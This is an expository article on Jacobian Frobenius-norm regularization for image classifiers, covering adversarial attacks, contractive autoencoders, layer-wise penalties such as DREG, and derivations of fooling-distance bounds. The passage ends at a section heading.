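# Jacobian Frobenius-norm regularization and random-projection estimators

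## What the Jacobian penalty is

Jacobian regularization is a way of training a neural network so that small changes to its input produce only small changes in its output. It adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, so training pushes those derivatives towards zero around the training examples. Researchers have applied it mostly to image classifiers, to improve accuracy when there are few training examples or to make the classifiers harder to fool.

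### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes D numbers as input, the pixel values, and outputs C numbers, one per class. For MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits, D is 784 and C is 10. CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, has 3,072 input values and ten classes, and the much larger ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The C outputs are raw scores called logits, written f(x) for an input x, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so the C values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

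Training adjusts the network's weights and biases to lower a loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained network classifies correctly.

A network can be highly accurate on clean images and still be very fragile. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed a network's predictions by adding perturbations too small to see, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Images made to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data. Research on the subject continues, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

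Part of the reason is arithmetic. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear score with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε of 0.01, the score rises by about 3, although each pixel value moves by only a hundredth of its range.

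Any statement about robustness needs a measure of perturbation size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the two relevant here. The L2 size of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity size is the largest change to any one pixel. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 but an L2 size of about 0.55. Changes that no adversary chose, such as sensor noise, blur or a different data source, are called natural perturbations.

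Five attacks recur in the experiments:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε along the sign of the loss gradient, in a single step.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack, repeats small FGSM steps from random starting points and pulls the image back inside the allowed size after each one.
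- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the class changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a weighted term that falls as a wrong class's logit overtakes the rest.
- AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds.

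Robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs altered by a specified attack of a specified size. The fooling distance is the length of the smallest perturbation found that changes the predicted class. Both can overstate a model's robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one failed. The best-known defense, adversarial training, runs an attack during training and fits the network to the altered images. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as choosing the network's parameters to minimize the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause.

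### The input-output Jacobian

The Jacobian J of a classifier at an input x is a matrix with C rows and D columns. The entry in row c and column i is the derivative of logit c with respect to pixel i, so each row is the gradient of one logit. For a small perturbation d,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J d,

with an error that shrinks like the square of the length of d. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Their logits are piecewise linear in the input, and for them the formula is exact until the perturbation switches some unit on or off.

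Two norms measure the size of J. The Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of J's squared entries. The spectral norm, ‖J‖₂, is the largest factor by which J can multiply a vector's L2 length.

For example, a toy classifier with three pixels and two classes might have a Jacobian J with rows (2, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1) at some input. The six squared entries add up to 10, so the Frobenius norm is √10, or about 3.16. The spectral norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. This matrix has 5 on the diagonal and −4 off it, so its eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the spectral norm is 3. J stretches vectors in the direction (4, 1, −1) by this factor.

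Suppose the logits at this input are 1.0 and 0.5 and the first class is correct. The logit gap, meaning the correct class's logit minus the largest other one, is 0.5. Lowering the first pixel by 0.1 gives J d = (−0.2, 0.2), so the logits become 0.8 and 0.7 and the prediction is still correct. Lowering the first two pixels by 0.1 and raising the third by 0.1 is a perturbation of the same L-infinity size. But it gives J d = (−0.3, 0.3), so the logits become 0.7 and 0.8 and the prediction is wrong. A perturbation along (1, −2, 2) has no first-order effect on the logits. The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size, which is why an adversary does much more damage than random noise of the same size.

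The spectral norm looks like the natural thing to penalize, since it measures the worst case. It also has a tidy global meaning. A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs, and as *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) notes, this equals the largest spectral norm of J over all inputs. But Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, who began from the spectral norm, gave it up for training because its gradient requires a singular value decomposition. They justified the Frobenius norm as a stand-in with the inequality

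‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r ‖J‖₂,

where r is the rank of J, which is at most C when there are fewer classes than pixels. With ten classes the two norms differ by a factor of at most 3.2; with a thousand, the factor could in principle reach 32. Penalties on other norms do exist. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025), which proposes a new one, takes the Frobenius, spectral and infinity norms as the standard choices to beat.

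### The training objective

With N training examples, the full objective is

(1/N) Σ [ cross-entropy at xₙ + λ ‖J(xₙ)‖_F² ],

where the sum runs over the examples and the weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. If λ grows without limit, the cheapest solution is a network whose logits ignore the input, which is perfectly stable and useless.

Papers define and apply the penalty differently, so the same λ can mean quite different things in two of them. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) uses λ/2 in place of λ. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) takes the square root of the summed squares and adds the penalty only in a second phase, after normal training.

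For a linear model f(x) = Wx + b, the Jacobian J equals the weight matrix W at every input, so the squared Frobenius norm of J is the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is therefore the same as L2 weight decay with the biases left out.

The identity no longer holds once the network has a hidden layer of ReLU units. The Jacobian becomes J(x) = W₂ S(x) W₁, where S(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is active at x and a 0 for each that is not, so the penalty depends on the data as well as the weights. Large weights add nothing to the penalty where their units are inactive or their effects cancel. Multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing W₂ by ten leaves the network's function and Jacobian unchanged, but can change its weight-decay term enormously. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative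 Models*, point out that the biases in such a network receive no gradient from the penalty, because they affect J only by determining which units are active.

Weight decay still limits the Jacobian indirectly, since the product of the layers' weight norms is an upper bound on the norm of J, but this control is loose. On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues measured an average Frobenius norm of 32.9 without regularization, 4.6 with weight decay and 1.1 with the Jacobian penalty, using the strength they had chosen for each regularizer.

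### Loss, probabilities or logits

One can differentiate three different outputs of a classifier with respect to its input, and the literature contains a penalty for each. The oldest, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 as double backpropagation, uses the loss. Sokolić and colleagues used the softmax probabilities. Hoffman and colleagues, like Jakubovitz and Giryes, used the logits, and that is the version meant here by the Jacobian penalty. (Contractive autoencoders, from 2011, apply the same norm to a network that learns features instead of classes.)

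The loss is a single number, so its derivatives form one gradient of length D and cost one backward pass. Varga and colleagues derive how it relates to J. Write the cross-entropy as minus the correct logit plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Its derivative with respect to logit k is then pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the softmax probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule,

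gradient of the loss = Jᵀ (p − y).

The loss-gradient penalty therefore measures J along only one direction and weights the result by the model's error. As the model fits its training data, p approaches y and the penalty shrinks, regardless of J. The Jacobian of the probabilities also shrinks, because it is J multiplied by diag(p) − ppᵀ, which goes to zero as one probability approaches 1.

The toy classifier shows the size of the effect. Its logits of 1.0 and 0.5 give probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38. Suppose that the first logit were 10.5 instead, with J unchanged:

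| Penalty on | Squared norm at logit gap 0.5 | Squared norm at logit gap 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.57 | 0.00000004 |
| Probabilities | 1.99 | 0.00000007 |
| Logits | 10 | 10 |

If training had widened the gap by scaling up all the logits, J would have grown with them and the logit penalty would have risen steeply.

Varga and colleagues found that the loss-gradient penalty needed more careful tuning than the others, which they attributed to this fading. On MNIST its best weight was typically 50, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 for a logit penalty. The same effect can also cause attacks that follow the loss gradient to fail. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose logits were so large that almost every entry of the loss gradient was computed as exactly zero. The model's robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy, but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by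 a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, made PGD effective again. This kind of failure is called gradient masking: the model's gradients make an attack ineffective, so the model looks more robust than it is.

The practical advantage of penalizing logits over probabilities is less clear than the algebra might suggest. Varga and colleagues compared the exact versions of both penalties on 2,000 MNIST training images and got test accuracies of 97.76% for logits and 97.63% for probabilities, a difference that was not statistically significant. The logit penalty also discourages changes that raise all logits by the same amount, even though these affect neither the probabilities nor the decision. And a network can lower the penalty without becoming more robust. For example, dividing every logit by ten makes the penalty a hundred times smaller but moves no decision boundary. Only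 the cross-entropy term counteracts this shrinking, because it usually rises as the logits of a well-fitted model get smaller.

So a small Jacobian is weak evidence of robustness unless it is compared with the logit gap. Raw norms are also hard to compare between papers. For undefended MNIST networks, Hoffman and colleagues report an average norm of 32.9, while Jakubovitz and Giryes report an average of 0.14. Differences in architecture, input scaling and logit scale can all change this number.

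### The price of the exact penalty

One backward pass computes the derivatives of a single number with respect to everything it depends on, so a pass from one logit back to the pixels gives one row of J. The exact penalty needs every row, so it takes C backward passes, which means ten for MNIST or CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet. Training must then differentiate the resulting penalty with respect to the weights. Jakubovitz and Giryes count the overhead as one additional back-propagation step per iteration, but they also say that this step has to cover a separate gradient for each class.

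Hoffman and colleagues judged this amount of computation prohibitive for problems the size of ImageNet. For their larger networks, Sokolić and colleagues had already switched to a layer-wise penalty, which treats each layer separately and takes less computation. The projected penalty instead estimates the sum of squared Jacobian entries from the gradient of one random weighted sum of the logits. It remains in use, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) adopts it because full Jacobians take so much computation.

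The Jacobian penalty is worth using if the gain in robustness, to both natural perturbations and deliberate attacks, justifies the extra computation and any loss of clean accuracy.

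## Feature-learning experiments: contractive autoencoders and contractive classifiers

The exact penalty takes a lot of computation because many layers lie between a classifier's pixels and its logits. For a single layer, the same norm has a formula that takes very little computation. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) used that formula in *Contractive Auto-Encoders* to learn features from unlabeled images. Later work on adversarial examples applied the idea to classifiers, where the formula gives the norm for each layer but not for the whole network.

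### The contractive autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder f turns an image x into a vector of features h = f(x), and its decoder g turns the features back into an image. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, for example the squared distance between x and g(f(x)), and needs no labels. Around 2011 researchers used autoencoders largely to prepare classifiers. They trained the encoder on images alone, discarded the decoder, added an output layer to the encoder, and fine-tuned the whole network using the labels.

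An autoencoder with more features than pixels can reconstruct every image perfectly by copying it, and the features are then no more useful than the pixels were. Some form of regularization has to rule this out. The contractive autoencoder minimizes

Σ [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ ‖J_f(x)‖_F² ],

where L is the reconstruction error and J_f is the Jacobian of the encoder, with one row per feature and one column per pixel.

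The penalty alone would favor an encoder that gives every image the same features. Reconstruction prevents this, since a decoder can't recover different images from identical features. But the encoder could still lower the penalty by shrinking all the features by a factor of a thousand, with the decoder multiplying them back up. Rifai and colleagues block this by tying the weights, which makes the decoder's weight matrix the transpose of the encoder's, so the two can only shrink together.

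Reconstruction also determines which directions escape the contraction. Suppose the data vary independently around zero along several directions, and that one linear feature with weight w encodes each direction. With tied weights the reconstruction is w² times the input. A direction along which the data have variance s² then contributes

s²(1 − w²)² + λw²

to the objective. The minimum lies at w² = 1 − λ/(2s²) if s² is larger than λ/2, and at w = 0 if it isn't. With λ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps w² = 0.95, while a direction with variance 0.01 disappears from the features altogether.

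Real images vary along different directions in different parts of pixel space. Rifai and colleagues assume that they lie close to a curved surface, the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Shifting or rotating an object moves an image along this surface, and most pixel noise moves it off. The encoder must distinguish neighboring training images to reconstruct them, so it stays sensitive to changes along the surface, while the contractive penalty makes it insensitive to changes off it. Unlike a linear encoder, a nonlinear one can be sensitive to different directions at different images.

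### The formula for one sigmoid layer

The encoder of Rifai and colleagues is a single layer of sigmoid units. Feature j is hⱼ = σ(aⱼ), where aⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ and σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so by the chain rule

∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ = hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) Wⱼᵢ.

Squaring these entries and adding them up gives

‖J_f(x)‖_F² = Σⱼ (hⱼ(1 − hⱼ))² Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ².

The inner sums don't depend on the image, and the outer factors come from the ordinary forward pass. The amount of computation is on the order of the input size times the number of hidden units, about the same as for the reconstruction error. With 784 pixels and 1,000 features, building the Jacobian by backpropagation would take 1,000 backward passes.

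For a linear layer, the penalty was weight decay. Here each unit's squared weights are multiplied by a factor that depends on how far the unit is from saturation. A unit is saturated when h is close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. The factor is 0.0625 at h = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at h = 0.99. A unit whose squared weights sum to 1 adds 0.0625 to the penalty at h = 0.5, while a unit with weights ten times as large adds only about 0.01 at h = 0.99. Training can therefore lower the penalty by saturating units, without making any weight small.

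This links the penalty to sparse autoencoders, which push most features towards zero, where the sigmoid is flat. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes the resulting representation as having fewer effective degrees of freedom around each point. Saturation can also be a problem under adversarial attack, because a saturated unit is flat near the training image but its large weights can make it change abruptly further away.

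### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder seeks similar stability by a different route. Training corrupts each image, with Gaussian noise or by setting random pixels to zero, and asks for a reconstruction of the clean version. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what this does when the noise is Gaussian with a small variance σ² and the error is squared distance. Writing r(x) for the reconstruction g(f(x)), the objective becomes

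E[ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖J_r(x)‖_F² ],

plus terms that vanish faster than σ². This is one instance of a general link between input noise and the Frobenius norm.

This objective penalizes the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, J_r, whereas the contractive autoencoder penalizes the encoder's. By the chain rule, J_r is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's, so training can lower the denoising penalty by flattening the decoder, which the classifier never uses. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) gave this as their reason for penalizing the encoder directly. They also noted that a flatter decoder can make the reconstruction error harder to reduce.

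Alain and Bengio's analysis makes the picture of escaping directions more exact. If r can be any smooth function, the best one satisfies

J_r(x) ≈ I + σ² H(x)

for small σ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logarithm of the data's probability density. Along a direction in which the data are normally distributed with variance s², the derivative of r is about 1 − σ²/s². It stays near 1 where the data vary a lot and drops where they vary little, as in the linear example.

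### Classification results

Rifai and colleagues compared six ways of learning 1,000 features: the contractive autoencoder, the plain autoencoder, the two denoising autoencoders, an autoencoder with weight decay, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model whose features have the same sigmoid form. They used each set of features to initialize a classifier with one hidden layer, then fine-tuned the classifier on the labels. They chose each method's settings, including the strength of its regularizer, by the classifier's accuracy on a validation set.

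The Jacobian norm was measured on validation images before fine-tuning. The published values are around 0.0001, which is too small for a working encoder with this many unsaturated units, so they were probably rescaled. The table gives each norm as a multiple of the contractive autoencoder's norm. A unit counts as saturated when its value is below 0.05 or above 0.95.

| Method | MNIST test error | Relative norm | Saturated units | Grayscale CIFAR-10 test error | Relative norm | Saturated units |
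|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14% | 1.0 | 86% | 47.86% | 1.0 | 86% |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 1.2 | 18% | 54.81% | 2.1 | 20% |
| Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 3.4 | 79% | – | – | – |
| Denoising, zeroed pixels | 1.57% | 10.8 | 68% | 49.03% | 2.0 | 81% |
| Weight decay | 1.68% | 6.8 | 13% | 55.03% | 14.5 | 23% |
| Plain | 1.78% | 24.0 | 50% | 55.47% | 18.7 | 23% |

On MNIST, the contractive autoencoder misclassified 114 of 10,000 test images, compared with 178 for the plain autoencoder. It made four fewer errors than the Gaussian denoising autoencoder, a difference well within chance. On grayscale CIFAR-10, its error rate was 7.6 percentage points lower than the plain autoencoder's, but still poor at about 48%.

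Rifai and colleagues point out that the average Jacobian norm correlates strongly with the final test error, though the ordering isn't perfect. On MNIST, denoising with zeroed pixels had a larger norm than weight decay but a lower error. On CIFAR-10, the two denoising methods had almost the same norm, but their errors differed by nearly six points. The correlation can't show that a smaller Jacobian caused the better accuracy, because there are only five or six methods per dataset and they differ in many ways besides the norm. Measuring norm and error at several values of λ in one method would have been a more direct test. The norms also describe the encoders before fine-tuning, which may have changed them.

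The saturation column shows that an encoder can have a small Jacobian with or without saturating most of its units. On MNIST, the contractive encoder saturated 86% of its units and the Gaussian denoising encoder only 18%, yet their Jacobian norms and errors were close. So heavy saturation wasn't necessary for good features on that dataset.

Stacking a second contractive layer on the first helped further. Rifai and colleagues compared this two-layer encoder with three-layer stacks of other kinds on a benchmark of seven harder problems. It had the lowest error on four, including a smaller MNIST set (2.48%, against 2.84% for the best alternative). But on digits over random-noise backgrounds its error was 10.90%, against 6.73% for a stack of Boltzmann machines. Evidently, making the encoder insensitive to tiny changes around the training images didn't make it robust to noise this large.

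### Spectra and contraction curves

The singular values of J_f show whether an encoder is mildly sensitive in all directions or very sensitive in a few, which a single norm can't distinguish. They are the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions; the largest is the spectral norm, and the sum of their squares is the squared Frobenius norm. On grayscale CIFAR-10, the contractive encoder had fewer large singular values than the others, and its spectrum fell off most steeply. The denoising encoder came second. Rifai and colleagues read the number of large singular values as a hint of the manifold's local dimension, and the result fits their account of which directions are not contracted.

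They also measured contraction further from the data. For each validation image, they drew random points at a distance r from it and divided the distance between the features by the distance between the inputs. The contraction curve plots the average of this ratio against r. For most methods the ratio fell steadily with distance, because more and more units saturate. For the contractive encoder it rose and then fell, peaking at about the largest distance between two training images.

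Scaling down all the features would contract equally at every distance, so the rising curve shows that the encoder was especially flat around the data. The flat region was wider with two contractive layers. *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* also extends the flat region by adding a penalty on second derivatives, which it estimates from random samples. However, all these curves average over random directions, so they give little information about the worst direction.

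### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used the penalty as a defense. They had first trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial images back into the originals. It corrected at least 90% of the errors when placed in front of an MNIST classifier. But the autoencoder and classifier together were easier to attack than the classifier alone. For a convolutional network, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They concluded that the classifier itself had to learn to be insensitive to small changes in its input.

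The objective they wrote down was the classification loss plus λ times the Frobenius norm of ∂y/∂x, where y is the network's output. Apart from the missing square, this is an input-output Jacobian penalty of the kind in the previous section. They judged it too expensive to compute and replaced it with a sum over layers,

Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖_F,

where h₀ is the image and the last h is the output. Each term involves one layer only, so the cheap formula applies. They called the result a Deep Contractive Network.

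Their attack, adapted from Szegedy and colleagues, looks for a small perturbation that causes an error, without a fixed limit on its size. The distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. (The formula in the paper lacks the square root, but the numbers make sense only with it.)

| MNIST network | Test error without → with penalty | Distortion without → with penalty |
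|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers of 100 and 100 | 1.8% → 2.3% | 0.084 → 0.107 |
| Hidden layers of 200 and 200 | 1.6% → 2.0% | 0.087 → 0.102 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 2.0% → 2.0% | 0.098 → 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% → 1.2% | 0.095 → 0.106 |

The attack still succeeded on every image, but an attack that can enlarge its perturbation freely will fool almost any network, so the useful measure is how large the perturbation has to be. By that measure, the gains were modest. For the 100-100 network, the perturbation had to be 27% larger, with an L2 length of about 3.0 instead of 2.4, but the network also made about 50 more errors on the 10,000 clean images. For the other three networks, the distortion rose by between 8% and 17%.

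Gu and Rigazio also compared the penalty with adding Gaussian noise during training, using the 200-200 network and a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise on the input alone gave a test error of 1.8% and a distortion of 0.095. Noise on the input and all hidden layers gave 2.0% and 0.099, against 2.0% and 0.102 for the penalty, so it was nearly as effective as the penalty at the same test error. Combining the penalty with input noise gave the largest distortion, 0.108, but also the largest test error, 2.2%. Gu and Rigazio report one figure per condition and no measure of variation between training runs, and the 0.003 gap in distortion is too small to settle which method is better. They favored the penalty partly for a practical reason, arguing that random noise needs many passes through the data to have its effect.

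### Why penalizing each layer constrains the network more

Small layer Jacobians guarantee a small Jacobian for the whole network, by the same kind of product bound as for weight norms. The reverse doesn't hold, because the effects of sensitive layers can cancel out.

For example, take a network with one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(10x), h₂ = ReLU(10x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

The output is 0 for negative x, rises steeply between 0 and 0.1, and is 1 above 0.1. This is a reasonable way to separate two classes. At a training example with x = 1, the derivative of y is 10 − 10 = 0, so the penalty on the whole map is zero. But the first layer's Jacobian has entries 10 and 10, and the second layer's has entries 1 and −1, so the sum of squares over both layers is 202.

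If rescaling gives each unit input weight a, the output weights must be 10/a and −10/a to leave the function unchanged. The layer-wise sum is then 2a² + 200/a², which is at least 40. For a boundary of slope k, the minimum is 4k. A layer-wise penalty therefore discourages a steep boundary even if no training examples lie near it, whereas the penalty on the whole map depends only on the slope at those examples. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that their substitute limits the network's capacity and doesn't necessarily lead to a minimum of the original objective.

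In *Learning Two-Layer Contractive Encodings*, Schulz and Behnke (2012) observed that one layer cannot compute some stable features. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They penalized the Jacobian of the whole two-layer encoder, which lets the first layer be sensitive as long as the second layer's features are stable. With 784 inputs and layers of 1,000 and 500 units, multiplying out one Jacobian takes about 390 million multiplications, some 300 times as many as a forward pass. To reduce the computation, they applied the penalty to one random image from each batch of 16.

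On rotated MNIST digits, the whole-map penalty gave a test error of 11.4%, compared with 13.2% for training and penalizing one layer at a time. On ordinary MNIST the errors were 1.4% and 1.6%. But the whole-map version also trained both layers together, which even without a penalty cut the error on rotated digits from 14.6% to 12.5%. Compared with the matching unpenalized runs, the layer-wise penalty reduced the error by 1.4 points and the whole-map penalty by 1.1. The experiment supports contraction in either form, but it doesn't show that the whole-map version did better because it penalized the whole map rather than each layer.

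### Criticism and the return in DREG

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, objected that the layer-wise penalty is hard to compute for wide layers, limits what the network can learn and lowers test accuracy. The first objection is puzzling, because the amount of computation they quote is proportional to the number of weights in the largest layer, and a forward pass needs that much anyway. The objection about accuracy agrees with Gu and Rigazio's own table, where the error rose for three of four networks.

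Nayebi and Ganguli instead trained for saturation directly, by penalizing each unit's distance from the flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid network on MNIST, accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.25 rose from 0% to 94.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.0%. Gradient masking could account for much of this gain, because saturation also shrinks the gradient that FGSM follows.

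Two papers from 2026 revived layer-wise penalties under the name DREG. In *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, Martnishn and Anderson (2026) argue that a penalty on the whole map can miss amplification inside the network. The threshold network above illustrates their concern, since its whole-map penalty is zero at x = 0.11, but lowering x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

Their penalty sums the squared Frobenius norms of the Jacobians from the input to each successive layer, so the last term covers the Jacobian of the whole map. They compute these Jacobians during the forward pass and say in one place that this takes about as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. But each Jacobian has a column for every input value, so the computation grows with the input size, as they state elsewhere.

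On MNIST, with ReLU layers of 512 and 256 units, DREG cut the 99th percentile of the input-gradient norm from 3.63 to 1.68, while accuracy fell from 97.97% to 97.24%. Spectral normalization, which limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, reduced the 99th percentile to 0.66 and accuracy to 95.90%. Martnishn and Anderson also report that DREG controls extreme gradients far better than an ordinary input-gradient penalty. However, in their smallest network with polynomial activations, the run with the input-gradient penalty had almost exactly the same gradients as the run with no penalty. The largest gradient was 26.945 in one and 26.946 in the other. The input-gradient penalty was evidently too weak to have any effect, so the comparison doesn't show whether penalizing each layer works better than penalizing the whole map.

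They also tested DREG on CIFAR-10, in a network whose final layers used polynomial activations. Under PGD attacks of L-infinity size 8/255, its accuracy was about one point higher than a standard network's. The activation function changed along with the penalty, so it isn't clear which helped.

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, kept the name but changed the penalty to

(1/L) Σₗ Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²,

where L is the number of layers, zᵢ is the input to unit i of layer l, φ′ is the derivative of its activation function and Wᵢ is its row of weights. With sigmoid units φ′ is h(1 − h), and each layer's term is exactly the 2011 formula of Rifai and colleagues. This version is also nearly the penalty of the Deep Contractive Network, with squared norms and equal weights for all layers.

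Martnishn did 960 training runs, one for each combination of six regularization settings, four activation functions, eight datasets and five random seeds. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with DREG and 76.27% with no regularizer. Over the 32 pairs of dataset and activation function, DREG's differences from no regularizer, weight decay and the input-gradient penalty were statistically significant, but its differences from spectral normalization (76.43%) and dropout (76.55%), which switches off random units during training, were not. DREG's largest advantage, 1.3 points over the average of the other methods, was on 3,500 MNIST images with 40% of the labels corrupted.

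The networks had only two or three fully connected hidden layers, and λ was the same throughout. Martnishn tested no adversarial attacks and cautions against extending the results to them.

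## Derivations: what a small Jacobian guarantees

The usual theoretical argument for the Jacobian penalty as a defense is an inequality from Jakubovitz and Giryes that relates the fooling distance to the logit gap and the Frobenius norm of J. The proof takes a few lines. The inequality is easy to overinterpret because it concerns the linear approximation of the network around a single image.

### The fooling-distance bound

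Let a be the correct class and b any other class, and write J_a and J_b for their rows of J. Under a small perturbation d, the difference between the two logits changes from f_a − f_b to about

f_a − f_b + (J_a − J_b) · d.

The prediction switches to b once this falls below zero. The shortest d that brings it to zero points directly against J_a − J_b, and its L2 length is

(f_a − f_b) / ‖J_a − J_b‖.

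This is the distance from a point to a plane, and DeepFool uses the same formula for the length of each step. The smallest such distance over all wrong classes b is the first-order fooling distance.

The Frobenius norm comes in through the inequality ‖u − v‖² ≤ 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖², which holds for any two vectors. The squared lengths of J_a and J_b are two of the C terms that add up to ‖J‖_F². So ‖J_a − J_b‖ is at most √2 ‖J‖_F whichever class b is, and

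first-order fooling distance ≥ logit gap / (√2 ‖J‖_F).

With a logit gap of 4 and a Frobenius norm of 2, the bound is 4/2.83, or about 1.41 in L2.

A perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε has an L2 length of at most ε√D, so dividing an L2 bound by √D gives an L-infinity bound. For 3,072 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 bound of 1.41 becomes an L-infinity bound of 0.0255, or about 6.5/255. This is less than 8/255, the size of the PGD attacks on DREG in the previous section. To cover 8/255, the logit gap would have to be about 2.46 times the Frobenius norm instead of twice.

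The conversion allows for the worst case, in which every pixel has the same influence on J_a − J_b. If only 100 pixels affected the logits, √100 would replace √D and the bound would be 36/255.

The L2 bound can be nearly tight or quite loose. In the toy classifier from the first section, with rows (2, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1) and a gap of 0.5, the bound is 0.112, while the first-order distance is 0.118. The bound is looser for ten classes whose rows are perpendicular and equally long. With a Frobenius norm of 2, each row has length 0.63. If the correct logit exceeds each of the others by 4, the first-order distance is 4.47, more than three times the bound.

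### Rescaling and shifting the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes the Jacobian norm but not the network's decisions or the bound. For example, doubling the logits doubles both the gap and the norm, so a network with gap 2 and norm 1 has the same bound of 1.41 as one with gap 4 and norm 2.

Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that the two parts of the training loss work together: the cross-entropy widens the gap, the penalty shrinks the norm, and so the fooling distance grows. But shrinking the logits also lowers the penalty, and the cross-entropy resists this only up to a point. Suppose there are two classes and one training image, with gap 4 and norm 2, and that training can only multiply all the logits by a factor s. With λ = 0.1, the objective is

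log(1 + e^(−4s)) + 0.4 s²,

which has its minimum at s ≈ 0.53. The norm falls from 2 to 1.06 and the penalty by 72%, yet the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Real training has other options and probably uses a mixture of them.

The norm can also change while the gap stays fixed. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit doesn't change the probabilities or the decision, but it adds the gradient of h to every row of J. In the toy classifier, adding 10 times the sum of the second and third pixels to both logits changes the rows to (2, 11, 10) and (−2, 10, 11). The Frobenius norm rises from 3.16 to 21.2, and the bound drops from 0.112 to 0.017. The difference between the rows is still (4, 1, −1), so the first-order distance is still 0.118.

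Subtracting the mean row, m, removes this effect. The squared norm splits into two parts,

‖J‖_F² = Σₖ ‖Jₖ − m‖² + C ‖m‖²,

and only the first affects decisions. For the toy classifier the first part is 9, with or without the added function. Using √9 as the norm in the bound gives 0.118, which is now exact. A network can remove the second part without changing a decision, by subtracting the average of its last layer's weight vectors from each of them. Some of the fall in the norm during training may come from this.

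Jakubovitz and Giryes compared their penalty with Cross-Lipschitz regularization, which penalizes the squared differences between all pairs of rows and therefore does not depend on m. The sum over all pairs is C times the first part of the split above, so both penalties need the same C gradients. Jakubovitz and Giryes nevertheless regarded Cross-Lipschitz regularization as requiring more computation, because ten classes form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

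### Random noise

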